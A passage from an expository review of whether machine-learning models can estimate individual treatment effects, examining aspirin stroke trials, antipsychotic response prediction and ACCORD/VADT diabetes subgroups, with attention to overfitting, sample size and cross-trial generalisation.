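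The random forest's near-perfect training score probably comes from memorization. A forest's prediction for a patient it was trained on depends heavily on that patient's own outcome. If a patient received aspirin and died, the forest fitted to the aspirin patients predicts a high risk for that patient, while the forest fitted to the untreated patients, which was not trained on that patient, predicts a more ordinary risk. Subtracting the two makes aspirin look harmful. For an aspirin patient who recovered, the same subtraction makes aspirin look helpful. The predicted effects therefore track the outcomes used to score them, and this agreement disappears with new patients.

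The model-based concordance for benefit, a variant of the c-for-benefit, hardly fell on held-out patients. For the logistic T-learner it went from 0.553 in training to 0.551, and the random forest still scored 0.616. But this variant replaces the observed outcomes with the model's own predicted risks, so it measures whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other. A model can score well on it even when its predictions are wrong.

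Testing the models on the other trial added little. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reports a c-for-benefit of 0.480 to 0.529 for models trained on the international trial and tested on the Chinese one, and 0.488 to 0.518 in the other direction. The models were already at chance on held-out patients, so they had almost no ranking ability to lose. The geographical split within the international trial gave similar results.

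Internal validation therefore worked in this case. The models' scores on the training patients were too optimistic, and testing on a held-out random third of the same trial was enough to reveal it. The held-out scores alone would have been grounds to reject nearly all of these models before trying them in China. The study is good evidence against trusting a model's fit to its own training data, but it includes no example of a model that convincingly passed internal validation and then failed elsewhere.

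#### The near-exception

The X-learner with BART comes closest to such an example. An X-learner first predicts outcomes separately for treated and untreated patients. It uses those predictions to estimate the outcome each patient would have had in the other group, then fits further models to the resulting estimates of individual effects. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) predicts by adding up many small decision trees. In the international trial, the combination's pseudo R-squared fell only from 0.430 in training patients to 0.426 in held-out patients.

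It did not do so well again. On held-out patients from the Chinese trial, it scored −2.660 for death or dependency, the outcome also used for the international trial. The other three scores are for death alone, so they don't come from exactly the same test. It scored −0.669 on held-out patients from the merged data, and −1.678 and −3.154 when trained on one trial and tested on the other.

A neural network called CVAE also did well in one cross-trial test. Its pseudo R-squared was 0.467 on the international trial data it was trained on and 0.492 on the Chinese trial. When it was trained on the Chinese trial and tested on the international one, it scored −3.190. Chen and colleagues list 74 pseudo R-squared scores on test patients across the two single-trial splits, the merged split and the two cross-trial tests. Only seven are above zero, each from a different method. With that many scores,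 a few good ones can easily arise by chance, and picking out the best afterwards would repeat the selection error described in the previous section.

### Why variation is so hard to detect

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods may not reliably estimate individual effects, even in the population used to train them. But the scores could also mean that aspirin's effect hardly varies with the characteristics the trials recorded. A test with enough patients could distinguish between these explanations, but this one was small for that purpose.

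About 18,000 international patients had complete data on death or dependency, so the held-out third contained about 6,000, half of them given aspirin. When the risk of the outcome is near 60%, the standard error of the difference between the arms (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{3000} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{3000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. Aspirin's average benefit is about 13 fewer dead or dependent patients per 1,000, which is also 1.3 points. The held-out third could not reliably show that aspirin works at all. A test on that many patients would find a statistically significant average benefit less than one time in five.

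Detecting variation in a treatment's effect is even harder. Suppose a trial tests whether a drug works better in men than in women, with $N$ patients divided equally by sex and treatment. The average effect is estimated by comparing two groups of $N/2$ patients, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The difference between the sexes is one treatment effect minus another, so estimating it involves four groups of $N/4$ patients, and its standard error is $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many patients.

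That factor of four applies when the difference is as large as the average effect itself. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) considers a difference half that size, which needs another factor of four. For aspirin, this would mean a benefit of roughly 1.6 points in one sex and 1.0 in the other. With a 60% risk, the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of a significant result are approximately:

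| What the trial has to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| An average benefit of 1.3 points | 45,000 |
| A difference of 1.3 points between two halves of the patients | 180,000 |
| A difference of 0.65 points between two halves | 710,000 |

The two stroke trials together had about 40,000 patients. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, found the same fourfold increase in required sample size in simulated trials, rising to 100 times or more when the difference in effect between subgroups was less than a fifth of the average effect. A trial can detect a difference twice the size of the average effect about as easily as the average effect itself.

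For the held-out international patients, the calculation implies that only very large variation in aspirin's effect could have been detected reliably. If a model split these patients into halves with higher and lower predicted benefit, the standard error of the difference in aspirin's effect between the halves would be about 2.5 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it, which means aspirin would have to prevent nearly 5 bad outcomes per 100 patients in one half and cause more than 2 per 100 in the other.

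Unlike a comparison of men and women, a model can combine 16 characteristics into a ranking that separates patients more sharply than any single characteristic. But it has to learn that ranking from about 12,000 training patients, whose outcomes are just as noisy. Noise also tends to make the differences it finds too large. If a difference is half the size of the average effect, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* shows that the estimates of this difference that do reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

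Repeating the split 1,000 times protects against one unlucky division of the patients, but every test set still comes from the same 18,000 people. The cross-trial tests had more patients because each used a whole trial instead of a third of one, although the predicted effects on death alone were smaller.

### A failed model or nothing to find

The c-for-benefit alone can't show whether a model has missed real variation in effects, because 0.5 is also the expected score when effects do not vary. Even if effects do vary, a good model might score barely above 0.5. Suppose aspirin's true effect varied around its 1.3-point average with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that it harmed about a quarter of patient types. By a rough calculation, a model that predicted each effect exactly would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.514. With 3,000 matched pairs of held-out patients, chance alone moves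 the score by about 0.01 in either direction, so a perfect model and a useless one could easily get the same score.

The two highest held-out scores, 0.524 and 0.522, are a little further from 0.5 than a single score would usually fall by chance. Both come from methods built on BART, which might be a faint sign of real variation. But they are the best two of 17, and the same methods scored 0.509 and 0.506 in the Chinese trial.

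The pseudo R-squared is more informative about the models. If aspirin's effect were the same for everyone, a model that predicted nearly the same effect for everyone would score close to zero. Scores of −2 or −5 show that many models predicted much more variation than the data from held-out patients supported, which is a failure whether or not aspirin's effect varies. The causal forest (0.053) and the Bayesian causal forest (−0.014) did about as well as the overall average, which is reasonable if the effect varies little between patients but disappointing if it varies a lot.

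Other evidence from the same trials suggests that the patient characteristics they recorded have little to do with aspirin's benefit. Thompson and colleagues analysed 39,166 patients with ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery, from these two trials and a smaller Italian one. Aspirin prevented clots in about 6 patients per 1,000 but caused serious bleeding in about 5 per 1,000, so there was good medical reason to expect the most benefit in patients at high risk of clots and low risk of bleeding.

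The difficulty was in identifying those patients. Models that predicted clots and bleeding from the recorded characteristics had AUCs of 0.56 and 0.57, barely above chance, and the two predicted risks tended to rise together. A model for death or dependency did much better, with an AUC of 0.77, but aspirin's benefit did not increase or decrease detectably with that risk either. (Thompson and colleagues trained these models on British and Italian patients and tested them on patients from 34 other countries, because they expected a random split to be too optimistic.)

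Thompson and colleagues recommend early aspirin for all patients with disabling ischaemic strokes, but their data don't rule out moderate variation in benefit. The 95% interval for the change in benefit as risk rises is compatible with a patient at 90% risk gaining about 5 points more than one at 30% risk, or about 3 points less. Brookes and colleagues advise against reading much into an apparent lack of variation unless the study was large enough to detect variation.

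In the published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a spread of predicted effects does not establish that true effects vary, and that models may find spurious subgroups when true effects are uniform. They also give a reason to think that aspirin's effect does vary in the general population, citing research in which it prevented platelet clumping less effectively in postmenopausal women than in men. That is evidence about a biological mechanism and does not show how much the benefit after a stroke varies. The preprint does not discuss the possibility that effects don't vary, and attributes the failures to overfitting or inadequate model design.

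### What the simulations add

Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on simulated trials of 20,000 patients, for which they had set the true effects. In one simulation, 20 characteristics influenced both the outcome and the effect of treatment through a logistic formula. Regression models with the correct form estimated the effects accurately, as did a T-learner using a support vector machine (another standard prediction method). The causal forest and the random-forest T-learner did poorly. Plots comparing predicted with observed effects showed which methods were inaccurate, because only those methods' plots differed between training and held-out patients. Replacing half the characteristics with discrete ones did not change the result.

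The simulations show that when the variation is strong and the model has the right form, 20,000 patients can be enough and the validation procedure can identify a good model. Logistic regression did not succeed with the real trials, perhaps because its formula was wrong for aspirin, the variation was too weak, or the trials did not record the characteristics that matter.

Another simulation makes the last two explanations more plausible. The researchers kept the same kind of population but gave the models only six characteristics, chosen because they had little influence on the treatment effect. Logistic regression, which had succeeded with all 20 characteristics, failed with these six. The method and the number of patients had not changed, so it failed because the six characteristics lacked useful information. Thompson and colleagues list several characteristics that might matter for aspirin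 but were not recorded in the stroke trials, including earlier blood clots, stomach ulcers, tiny bleeds visible on brain scans and genetic differences in how people process the drug.

In all three settings simulated in Chen and colleagues' preprint, the treatment effect varied between patients. Simulating one trial where every patient had the same 1.3-point benefit, and another where the benefit varied by a few points, would have shown which scores to expect in each case and how often the tests could distinguish the two.

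Under either explanation, a doctor who knows only these characteristics has no reliable basis in any of the models for withholding aspirin from a stroke patient who has no medical reason to avoid it. Chen and colleagues point out that withholding aspirin from patients predicted to be harmed could leave patients worse off than treating everyone, even if aspirin's effect does not vary at all, because the untreated patients would lose the average benefit.

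## Antipsychotic trials and prediction at the level of chance

Research on antipsychotic drugs comes closer than the aspirin study to showing models that work within a trial but fail outside it. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, published in *Science*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve over four weeks of treatment. The models do not estimate how much of any improvement is due to the drug, so the study is only indirect evidence about treatment-effect models.

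*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) used data from five international trials that had randomized patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo. The researchers trained a random forest and an elastic net on characteristics recorded before treatment. An elastic net is a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. The trials followed similar procedures but enrolled very different people, with a mean age of 15 in one and almost 70 in another.

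All five trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. Researchers turn these ratings into a yes-or-no outcome in several ways. "Response" usually means that the total score fell by some percentage, such as 25% or 50%. "Remission" means that none of eight core symptoms is worse than mild. Chekroud and colleagues tested four such definitions.

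### Accuracy at each stage

PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) gives the main results for the study's 1,513 patients. The models were 66% to 77% accurate within the trial used to develop them. They were no more than 50% accurate in the other trials, whichever definition of response or remission the researchers used. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth, a form of leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, raised accuracy only to about 54%.

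The range of 66% to 77% does not distinguish between patients the models were trained on and patients held out from the same trial. *WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier analysis, makes this distinction. It fitted elastic nets with 125 predictors to five antipsychotic trials with 1,511 patients, defining response as a 25% fall in the PANSS score. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of responders and the share of non-responders that a model identifies correctly. Chance on this measure is 50%, even if most patients have the same outcome.

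| Patients used for testing | Balanced accuracy, lowest to highest of the five trials |
|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 74.6% to 100% |
| Same trial, 10-fold cross-validation | 50% to 73.7% |
| Same trial, a held-out half | 48% to 60.6% |
| The four other trials, averaged | 50.5% to 54.2% |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 48.9% to 58.7% |

The perfect score on training patients is weak evidence that the model can predict outcomes for new patients, because a regression with more predictors than patients can usually fit every outcome in its training data. The smallest trial in the *Science* study had only about 100 patients.

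Chekroud concludes that accuracy estimated within one trial, even by cross-validation, is drastically higher than accuracy in other trials. The best cross-validated score, 73.7%, supports this, but scores on held-out halves of the trials were already close to chance and not much better than scores in other trials. The held-out scores alone were good reason to doubt most of these models.

Part of the difference between the two internal tests may come from the amount of training data. Ten-fold cross-validation trains a model on nine tenths of the patients and tests it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every patient has been in a test set, so each model is trained on almost twice as many patients as it would be with a half-and-half split. Chance also affects the scores. With 100 test patients, the 95% margin of error on balanced accuracy is about ±10 percentage points, and the highest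 of five scores is probably inflated by chance. So the gap between 73.7% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of a change of setting.

### Three explanations and a reply

Inside Precision Medicine lists three reasons that Chekroud and colleagues gave for the failure. The patients may have differed too much, since a schizophrenia diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness. The trials may not have collected the type or amount of data needed for good predictions. Or outcomes may depend on context, such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients.

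If the models failed because the trials enrolled different mixes of patients, and the trials had recorded the relevant differences, the problem was covariate shift, which more varied training data could reduce. If similar patients did better in one trial than in another because of how the trials were run, it was conditional shift. Missing predictors would lower accuracy even on held-out patients from the same trial, so they cannot by themselves explain a drop between trials unless the missing characteristics were more common in some trials than in others. Chekroud told PsychiatryOnline that the models were probably picking up idiosyncrasies of small datasets. Such overfitting would cause failure in new patients even if the trials were identical.

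Hieronymus and colleagues tested that last possibility. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials of two antipsychotics, risperidone and paliperidone, including the five trials that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They suspected that the original models had too many predictors (217 for the elastic net and 137 for the random forest) for training sets of 1,032 to 1,414 patients. Adding predictors improves a model only until the harm from the useless ones outweighs the benefit from the useful ones, which statisticians call the peaking phenomenon.

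To rule out differences between trials as a cause, Hieronymus and colleagues mixed the patients from all 18 trials and drew training and test sets at random. They kept 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received an antipsychotic. Then they added columns of random numbers until the models had as many predictors as the original models. The average balanced accuracy for predicting remission fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for the elastic net and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the random forest. Adding useless predictors therefore lowered accuracy to about the level that Chekroud and colleagues had reported, even though the training and test patients came from the same pool.

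This doesn't prove that useless predictors caused the original failure. The extra predictors in the *Science* study were real measurements, and some may have been informative. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that differences between trials could still have contributed. But they also made the comparison that most directly separates the two causes. They trained a combination of five models on 17 trials, tested it on the 18th, and compared the score with scores from random splits of the same size. For 16 of the 18 trials, the score was within the 95% range for random splits. With 18 comparisons, one or two results outside that range would not be surprising, so leaving out a whole trial seems to have made little difference to the score.

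Balanced accuracy on randomly held-out patients also rose with more training data, from 0.60 with 384 patients to 0.63 with 4,384. In three further trials that compared active drugs, it reached 0.68. Those three trials are the better evidence, because the researchers had used all 18 original trials to choose the models' settings and had picked predictors that looked promising in earlier analyses. The external score may have been higher than the internal one because outcomes were easier to predict in the new trials, which had fewer dropouts and no patients on placebo.

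None of these scores is high enough to guide treatment, as Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the models may depend on the trivial fact that a patient whose symptoms are only slightly above the threshold for remission needs little improvement to cross it.

Simulations by Hieronymus and colleagues suggest why progress has been slow. With 1,600 training patients, 50 weak predictors (each with a correlation of 0.05 with the outcome) and 450 useless ones, an elastic net achieved only 41% of the best possible performance. When the correlations were 0.15, it achieved 93%. They infer that the data usually collected in trials contain no strong, simple predictors, because researchers would have found them by now.

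### Tests with richer data

Researchers disagree about what to collect instead. Joshua Gordon, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested inexpensive computer tasks that measure how well a patient's brain performs particular functions. Chekroud doubted that genetic tests and brain scans could be scaled up enough.

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, included two cognitive tests among 91 predictors. They used data from an American trial of 594 patients with long-standing schizophrenia and a European trial of 323 patients in their first episode of psychosis. The two groups were very different. The mean age was 41 in the American trial and 26 in the European one, and after three months 30.5% of the American patients were in remission, compared with 67.8% of the European patients.

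Models of remission generalized from each trial to the other. The model trained on the American trial had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% under cross-validation and 63.5% in the European trial. The model trained on the European trial had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% under cross-validation and 65.7% in the American trial. A cognitive test of matching symbols to digits was among the important predictors in both models.

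Models predicting a 25% reduction in symptoms were weak within each trial and failed when tested on the other. Remission depends on how ill a patient is at the end of a trial, which is closely related to how ill the patient was at the start, while a percentage reduction measures change. Coutts and colleagues checked whether starting severity explained the remission results by dividing the American patients into four groups by severity. The remission model was most accurate in the two middle groups, at 60% to 62%, which they take as a sign that it also used other information. But its accuracy in every group was lower than its overall 69%, so starting severity probably accounts for some of its success.

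A model can also distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients in a new population but give the wrong percentages. This happened when Coutts and colleagues applied the American model to the European patients. It overestimated their risk of not reaching remission, so a doctor who took its percentages literally would have been too pessimistic.

*Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans from two depression trials, one American and one Canadian. Its best models, each trained on one trial, combined clinical data with the connectivity of one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, and predicted response to a drug in the other trial with a balanced accuracy of 63% to 65%. Only the test of the Canadian model on American patients was properly external. The American model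 used brain connections already selected with the Canadian model, so the Canadian outcomes had influenced the model they were meant to test.

Some psychiatric predictions still work despite differences between clinics. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model with five predictors, including neuroticism and childhood emotional abuse, on 366 inpatients at one German hospital. Its predictions of depression severity correlated with the true scores at 0.48 to 0.73 in nine other samples. But the model estimates how depressed people are now, which is easier than predicting how they will respond to treatment.

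### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Even a perfect prediction of who will recover on a drug would not show whom the drug helps. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of remission with the drug and 58% without it, while another has a 30% chance with it and 15% without. An outcome model would correctly rank the first patient higher, but the drug raises the second patient's chance of remission by 15 percentage points and the first's by only 2.

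Among patients with four-week outcomes in the 18 antipsychotic trials, 36.4% of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on placebo. If the drugs never prevented a remission, about 31 of every 36 remissions on an antipsychotic would have happened on placebo too. Most of the remissions that a model is trained to recognise might therefore have happened without the drug. The true effect may be larger, because about 39% of the placebo patients had no four-week outcome, compared with 28% of those on antipsychotics, and patients who were doing badly may have been the most likely to leave.

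Zhukovsky and colleagues also tested their depression models on patients who had taken a placebo, which directly checks whether the models predict anything specific to the drugs. A model trained on clinical data from Canadian patients taking escitalopram had an AUC of 0.58 for American patients taking a similar drug, sertraline, and 0.63 for those taking placebo. Adding each patient's improvement in the first two weeks raised the AUCs to 0.68 and 0.71. These two models did no better for patients on the drug, so they may have identified people who tend to recover with or without one. Other models did better for patients on a drug. With brain data added to the first model, the AUC was 0.62 for the same sertraline patients and 0.57 for those taking placebo. A clinical model trained on the American sertraline patients had an AUC of 0.59 for the Canadian patients on escitalopram and 0.52 for the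 American placebo group. With only 110 to 138 patients in each group, differences of this size in either direction could easily be chance, so the check is inconclusive.

*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, distinguishes "prognostic" characteristics, which predict recovery under any treatment, from "predictive" ones, which predict different responses to different treatments. Only predictive characteristics can help a doctor choose between drugs, and most of the studies in the review do not formally separate the two.

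Effects should generally be harder to predict than outcomes, because an estimated effect is the difference between two predicted outcomes. Suppose a model's estimate of a patient's chance of remission is typically off by 5 percentage points with the drug and by 5 points without it. If the errors are independent, the estimated effect will typically be off by about 7 points ($\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$). Chances of remission might range from 10% to 70%, so an outcome model with errors of 5 points would still be useful. But if the drug's benefit ranges only from 0 to 10 points, errors of 7 points would hide most of the variation. The roughly 1,500 patients in these trials were too few for accurate outcome predictions from 200 predictors. Learning how the drug's effect varies would normally take several times as many patients.

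Treatment effects can, in one respect, be easier to predict in a new setting than outcomes. If every patient in a new hospital is 10 percentage points more likely to recover, with or without the drug, an outcome model's predictions will be 10 points too low, but the predicted treatment effects will still be right. So if an outcome model fails in a new trial, that is a reason to doubt a treatment-effect model built from similar data, but it does not show that the treatment-effect model would fail too.

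It is also unclear how much the effect of antipsychotics varies. One way to investigate is to compare the spread of outcomes in the two arms of a trial. If $Y(0)$ is a patient's improvement on placebo and $\tau$ is the additional improvement due to the drug, then

$$\text{Var}(Y(0) + \tau) = \text{Var}(Y(0)) + \text{Var}(\tau) + 2\,\text{Cov}(Y(0), \tau).$$

If the drug helped everyone equally, the last two terms would be zero and the spread would be the same in both arms. But the spread could also be the same if effects varied and the drug helped patients most when they would improve least on placebo, because the covariance would then be negative. No trial can measure that covariance directly. *Understanding variability* recounts that McCutcheon and colleagues first found that response varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo, then reanalysed the same 17,202 patients and found that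 it varied more. They had first assumed that patients who improve more on placebo also gain more from the drug, but they found the opposite in the later analysis.

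## Blood-sugar subgroups carried from one diabetes trial to another

The antipsychotic models predicted outcomes, not treatment effects. In type 2 diabetes, researchers found subgroups in which intensive blood-sugar control had different effects on mortality, then looked for the same differences in a second trial. Intensive control uses extra drugs or higher doses to bring blood sugar close to normal. The ACCORD trial randomized 10,251 patients in North America to intensive or standard control. Its organisers stopped the intensive treatment early because of excess deaths. By the end of follow-up, 7.6% of the intensive group had died, compared with 6.4% of the standard group.

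### The four subgroups in ACCORD

Basu, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics Associated With Decreased or Increased Mortality Risk From Glycemic Therapy*, used a causal forest to look for patients whom intensive control had helped or harmed. The most important characteristic in the forest was the haemoglobin glycation index, which compares two blood tests, HbA1c and fasting glucose. HbA1c is the percentage of a patient's haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells) with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Fasting glucose measures blood sugar at a single moment.

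The index is the patient's measured HbA1c minus the HbA1c predicted from their fasting glucose. In ACCORD, the predicted value was 6.8 + 0.009 × fasting glucose in mg/dL. A patient with a fasting glucose of 200 has a predicted HbA1c of 8.6%. If their measured value is 9.4%, their index is +0.8.

A high index could mean that a patient's blood sugar rises sharply after meals, which a fasting test misses. It could also mean that sugar attaches to the patient's haemoglobin more readily than usual. In that case, a doctor who keeps adding drugs until HbA1c reaches a target might push the patient's actual blood sugar too low.

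Basu and colleagues summarised the forest as a single decision tree. It first separates patients with an index of at least 0.44. It then splits the rest at a body mass index (BMI) of 30, the usual threshold for obesity, and splits the non-obese patients at age 61. Intensive control lowered mortality by 2.3 percentage points in non-obese patients under 61 in the low-index group, and raised it by 3.7 points in the high-index group.

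The evidence of benefit was weak because it came from only 25 deaths, 7 among 424 patients on intensive control and 18 among 453 on standard control. The researchers called these numbers too small. The evidence of harm was stronger, with 143 deaths on intensive control and 91 on standard control in groups of about 1,250 each.

The researchers built 4,000 trees from random halves of the trial and chose the summary tree most consistent with them. They then calculated the effects in its subgroups using the whole trial, so neither figure comes from held-out patients. The index was the first split in 60% of the trees, so the result did not depend on one lucky division of the data. But every tree drew on the same 10,251 people, and a chance pattern among them could recur in thousands of trees.

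In *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu (2018) simulated a trial of 6,000 patients in which the treatment effect did not depend on any patient characteristic. A causal forest summarised by a tree still produced 24 subgroups. Within these false subgroups, treated and untreated patients tended to differ in other ways. Basu and colleagues' analysis of ACCORD was less prone to this error because they found no such imbalance in the recorded characteristics and required each subgroup to contain at least 5% of the patients.

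### The same subgroups among veterans

*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effects based on causal forests* (Raghavan, Josey and colleagues, 2021) applied the same tree to the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), which had compared intensive and standard control in 1,791 American veterans. The researchers, three of whom had also worked on the ACCORD analysis, kept that analysis's cut-offs and its formula for the index. The table gives the change in mortality with intensive control, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers mean fewer deaths.

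| Subgroup | ACCORD | VADT | VADT, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower index, BMI under 30, under 61 | −2.3 (−4.5 to −0.2) | +2.2 (−6.0 to 10.4) | −6.7 (−19.7 to 6.3) |
| Lower index, BMI under 30, 61 or older | +0.7 (−1.6 to 3.1) | +3.4 (−7.3 to 14.2) | −0.8 (−10.0 to 8.5) |
| Lower index, BMI 30 or more | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.1) | +2.4 (−2.9 to 7.7) | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.5) |
| High index | +3.7 (1.5 to 6.0) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.1) | +1.3 (−5.1 to 7.7) |

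Without reweighting, the subgroup that had seemed to benefit from intensive control did worse with it, and the subgroup that had seemed to be harmed did slightly better.

But VADT was a weak test of the apparent benefit. Only 140 veterans were in that subgroup, so even if intensive control lowered their mortality by 2.3 points, the trial had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. The two trials' estimates for this subgroup differ by 4.5 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 13.

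The result for the high-index subgroup is more informative because it included 940 veterans. The estimates again differ by 4.5 points, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 9, so chance is a less plausible explanation. ACCORD's 3.7 points may also have been too high, since the researchers had searched the same data for the subgroups with the most extreme effects. Without a held-out estimate from ACCORD, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from overfitting and how much from the change of trial.

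### How the trials differed

| | ACCORD | VADT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 39% | 3% |
| Mean HbA1c at entry | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Taking insulin at entry | 35% | 52% |
| Patients with a high index | 24.7% | 52.5% |
| HbA1c target, intensive control | Below 6.0% | At least 1.5 points below the standard group |
| HbA1c target, standard control | 7.0% to 7.9% | No fixed range |
| Median follow-up | 4.9 years | 5.6 years |

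The larger share of high-index patients in VADT can't by itself explain the reversal, because it changes the average effect across the trial, not the effect within each subgroup. If ACCORD's four subgroup effects had held exactly in VADT, its mix of patients would have produced an average increase in mortality of about 2.1 points. The observed increase was 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.9, so the average doesn't rule out ACCORD's pattern.

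Patients within a subgroup can still differ between trials. The tree uses only three characteristics, so the high-index subgroup was mostly male in VADT and probably included many women in ACCORD. If the treatment affects men and women differently, its effect in the subgroup will differ between the trials. Raghavan and colleagues' reweighting was meant to remove this difference in patient characteristics, called covariate shift. It gave more weight to veterans who resembled ACCORD's patients, so that the two trials' average characteristics matched.

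After reweighting, the four effects were in the same order as in ACCORD, from −6.7 points in the first subgroup to +1.3 in the high-index subgroup. The researchers infer that differences between the patients explain at least part of the original disagreement. That may be right, but all four intervals include zero. The gap between the first subgroup and the high-index subgroup was 8 points, with a rough interval from −6 to 22, which is compatible with ACCORD's gap of 6 points, no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction.

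The estimates are so imprecise partly because VADT had only 52 women. To match ACCORD's share of women, each of them would have to count about 21 times as much as each man. Weights that uneven would leave the trial about as informative as one with 330 patients, even before adjusting for anything else. If women made up 3% of the first subgroup too, it contained about four of them, and their outcomes would account for more than a third of its result. (The interval for obese patients became narrower after reweighting, which can happen if few of the heavily weighted patients die. It probably understates the uncertainty.)

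Reweighting also moved the average effect away from ACCORD's. Averaged using ACCORD's subgroup shares, the reweighted results show intensive control lowering mortality by about 0.5 points, whereas in ACCORD it raised mortality by 1.2 points. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the restored order as a successful replication.

Reweighting also could not make the treatments alike. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, the median HbA1c at the end of ACCORD was 6.4% with intensive control and 7.5% with standard control, compared with 6.9% and 8.4% in VADT. ACCORD therefore tested lowering moderately high blood sugar to nearly normal, while VADT tested a larger reduction from a higher level. Similar patients could respond differently to those two changes, which would be conditional shift.

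### Why similar variable importance did not help

Raghavan and colleagues also fitted a new causal forest to each trial and compared how the two forests ranked characteristics by importance. The rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.75 in the paper's abstract and 0.717 in its results. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.75 means that the forests put seven of every eight pairs of characteristics in the same order.

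But variable importance measures how often a forest splits on a characteristic, with more weight on splits near the top of the trees:

$$\text{importance}(j) = \frac{\sum_k A_{jk}/(k^2 B_k)}{\sum_k 1/k^2}$$

$A_{jk}$ is the number of splits on characteristic $j$ at depth $k$, and $B_k$ is the total number of splits at that depth. The formula does not account for which side of a split benefited. If a treatment helped younger patients and harmed older ones in one trial, and did the reverse in another, age could have the same importance in both.

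Some of the agreement may come from how forests split data rather than from treatment effects. A forest can split a continuous measurement such as cholesterol at many points, but a yes-or-no characteristic at only one. It can rarely split on a characteristic that applies to 1% or 2% of patients, because one of the resulting groups would be below the minimum size. Two forests could therefore both rank laboratory measurements above rare medical conditions even if the treatment affected everyone equally. The ten highest-ranked characteristics in the combined data were all continuous.

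The rankings also matched less closely on the characteristics that define the ACCORD subgroups. Age ranked second in both trials, but the glycation index fell from first in ACCORD to ninth in VADT, and BMI fell from fourth to fifteenth.

### Subgroups from the combined trials

Raghavan and colleagues then combined the trials, fitted another forest and summarised it as a tree with seven subgroups. The abstract describes their effects as similar in both trials. The new tree uses diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading), BMI, kidney function and age. The glycation index, the first split in the original tree, does not appear. These are the changes in mortality for five of the subgroups:

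| Subgroup | ACCORD | VADT |
|---|---|---|
| Diastolic pressure under 65 | +3.8 (0.9 to 6.7) | +10.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Pressure 65 or more, BMI 35 or more, 62 or older | +4.5 (0.8 to 8.1) | +9.5 (−5.8 to 24.8) |
| Pressure 65 or more, BMI under 35, under 61, weaker kidney function | −2.9 (−5.3 to −0.5) | −3.1 (−8.4 to 2.1) |
| Pressure 65 or more, BMI under 35, 61 to 67 | +2.7 (0.5 to 5.0) | −1.1 (−10.1 to 8.0) |
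| Pressure 65 or more, BMI under 35, 67 or older | −2.6 (−5.7 to 0.5) | −1.7 (−10.0 to 6.7) |

Four of these effects have the same sign in both trials, but the effect for patients aged 61 to 67 does not. The agreement is weak evidence because the researchers used both trials to find the subgroups. If treatment greatly helped a subgroup in one trial and greatly harmed it in the other, the effects would partly cancel in the combined data, and the algorithm would be less likely to select that subgroup. Effects in the selected subgroups will therefore tend to agree across the trials even if the differences between subgroups are due to chance. ACCORD also supplied 85% of the patients, so the combined results mostly reflect that trial.

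The age pattern is another reason for caution. Among patients with a BMI under 35 and higher diastolic pressure, intensive control appears to help some under 61, harm those from 61 to 67 and help those over 67. The pattern has no obvious medical explanation, and Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are hard to relate to physiology. The result for low diastolic pressure is more promising because it is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero in both trials. It also fits earlier research on blood pressure in VADT, but that research used the same veterans.

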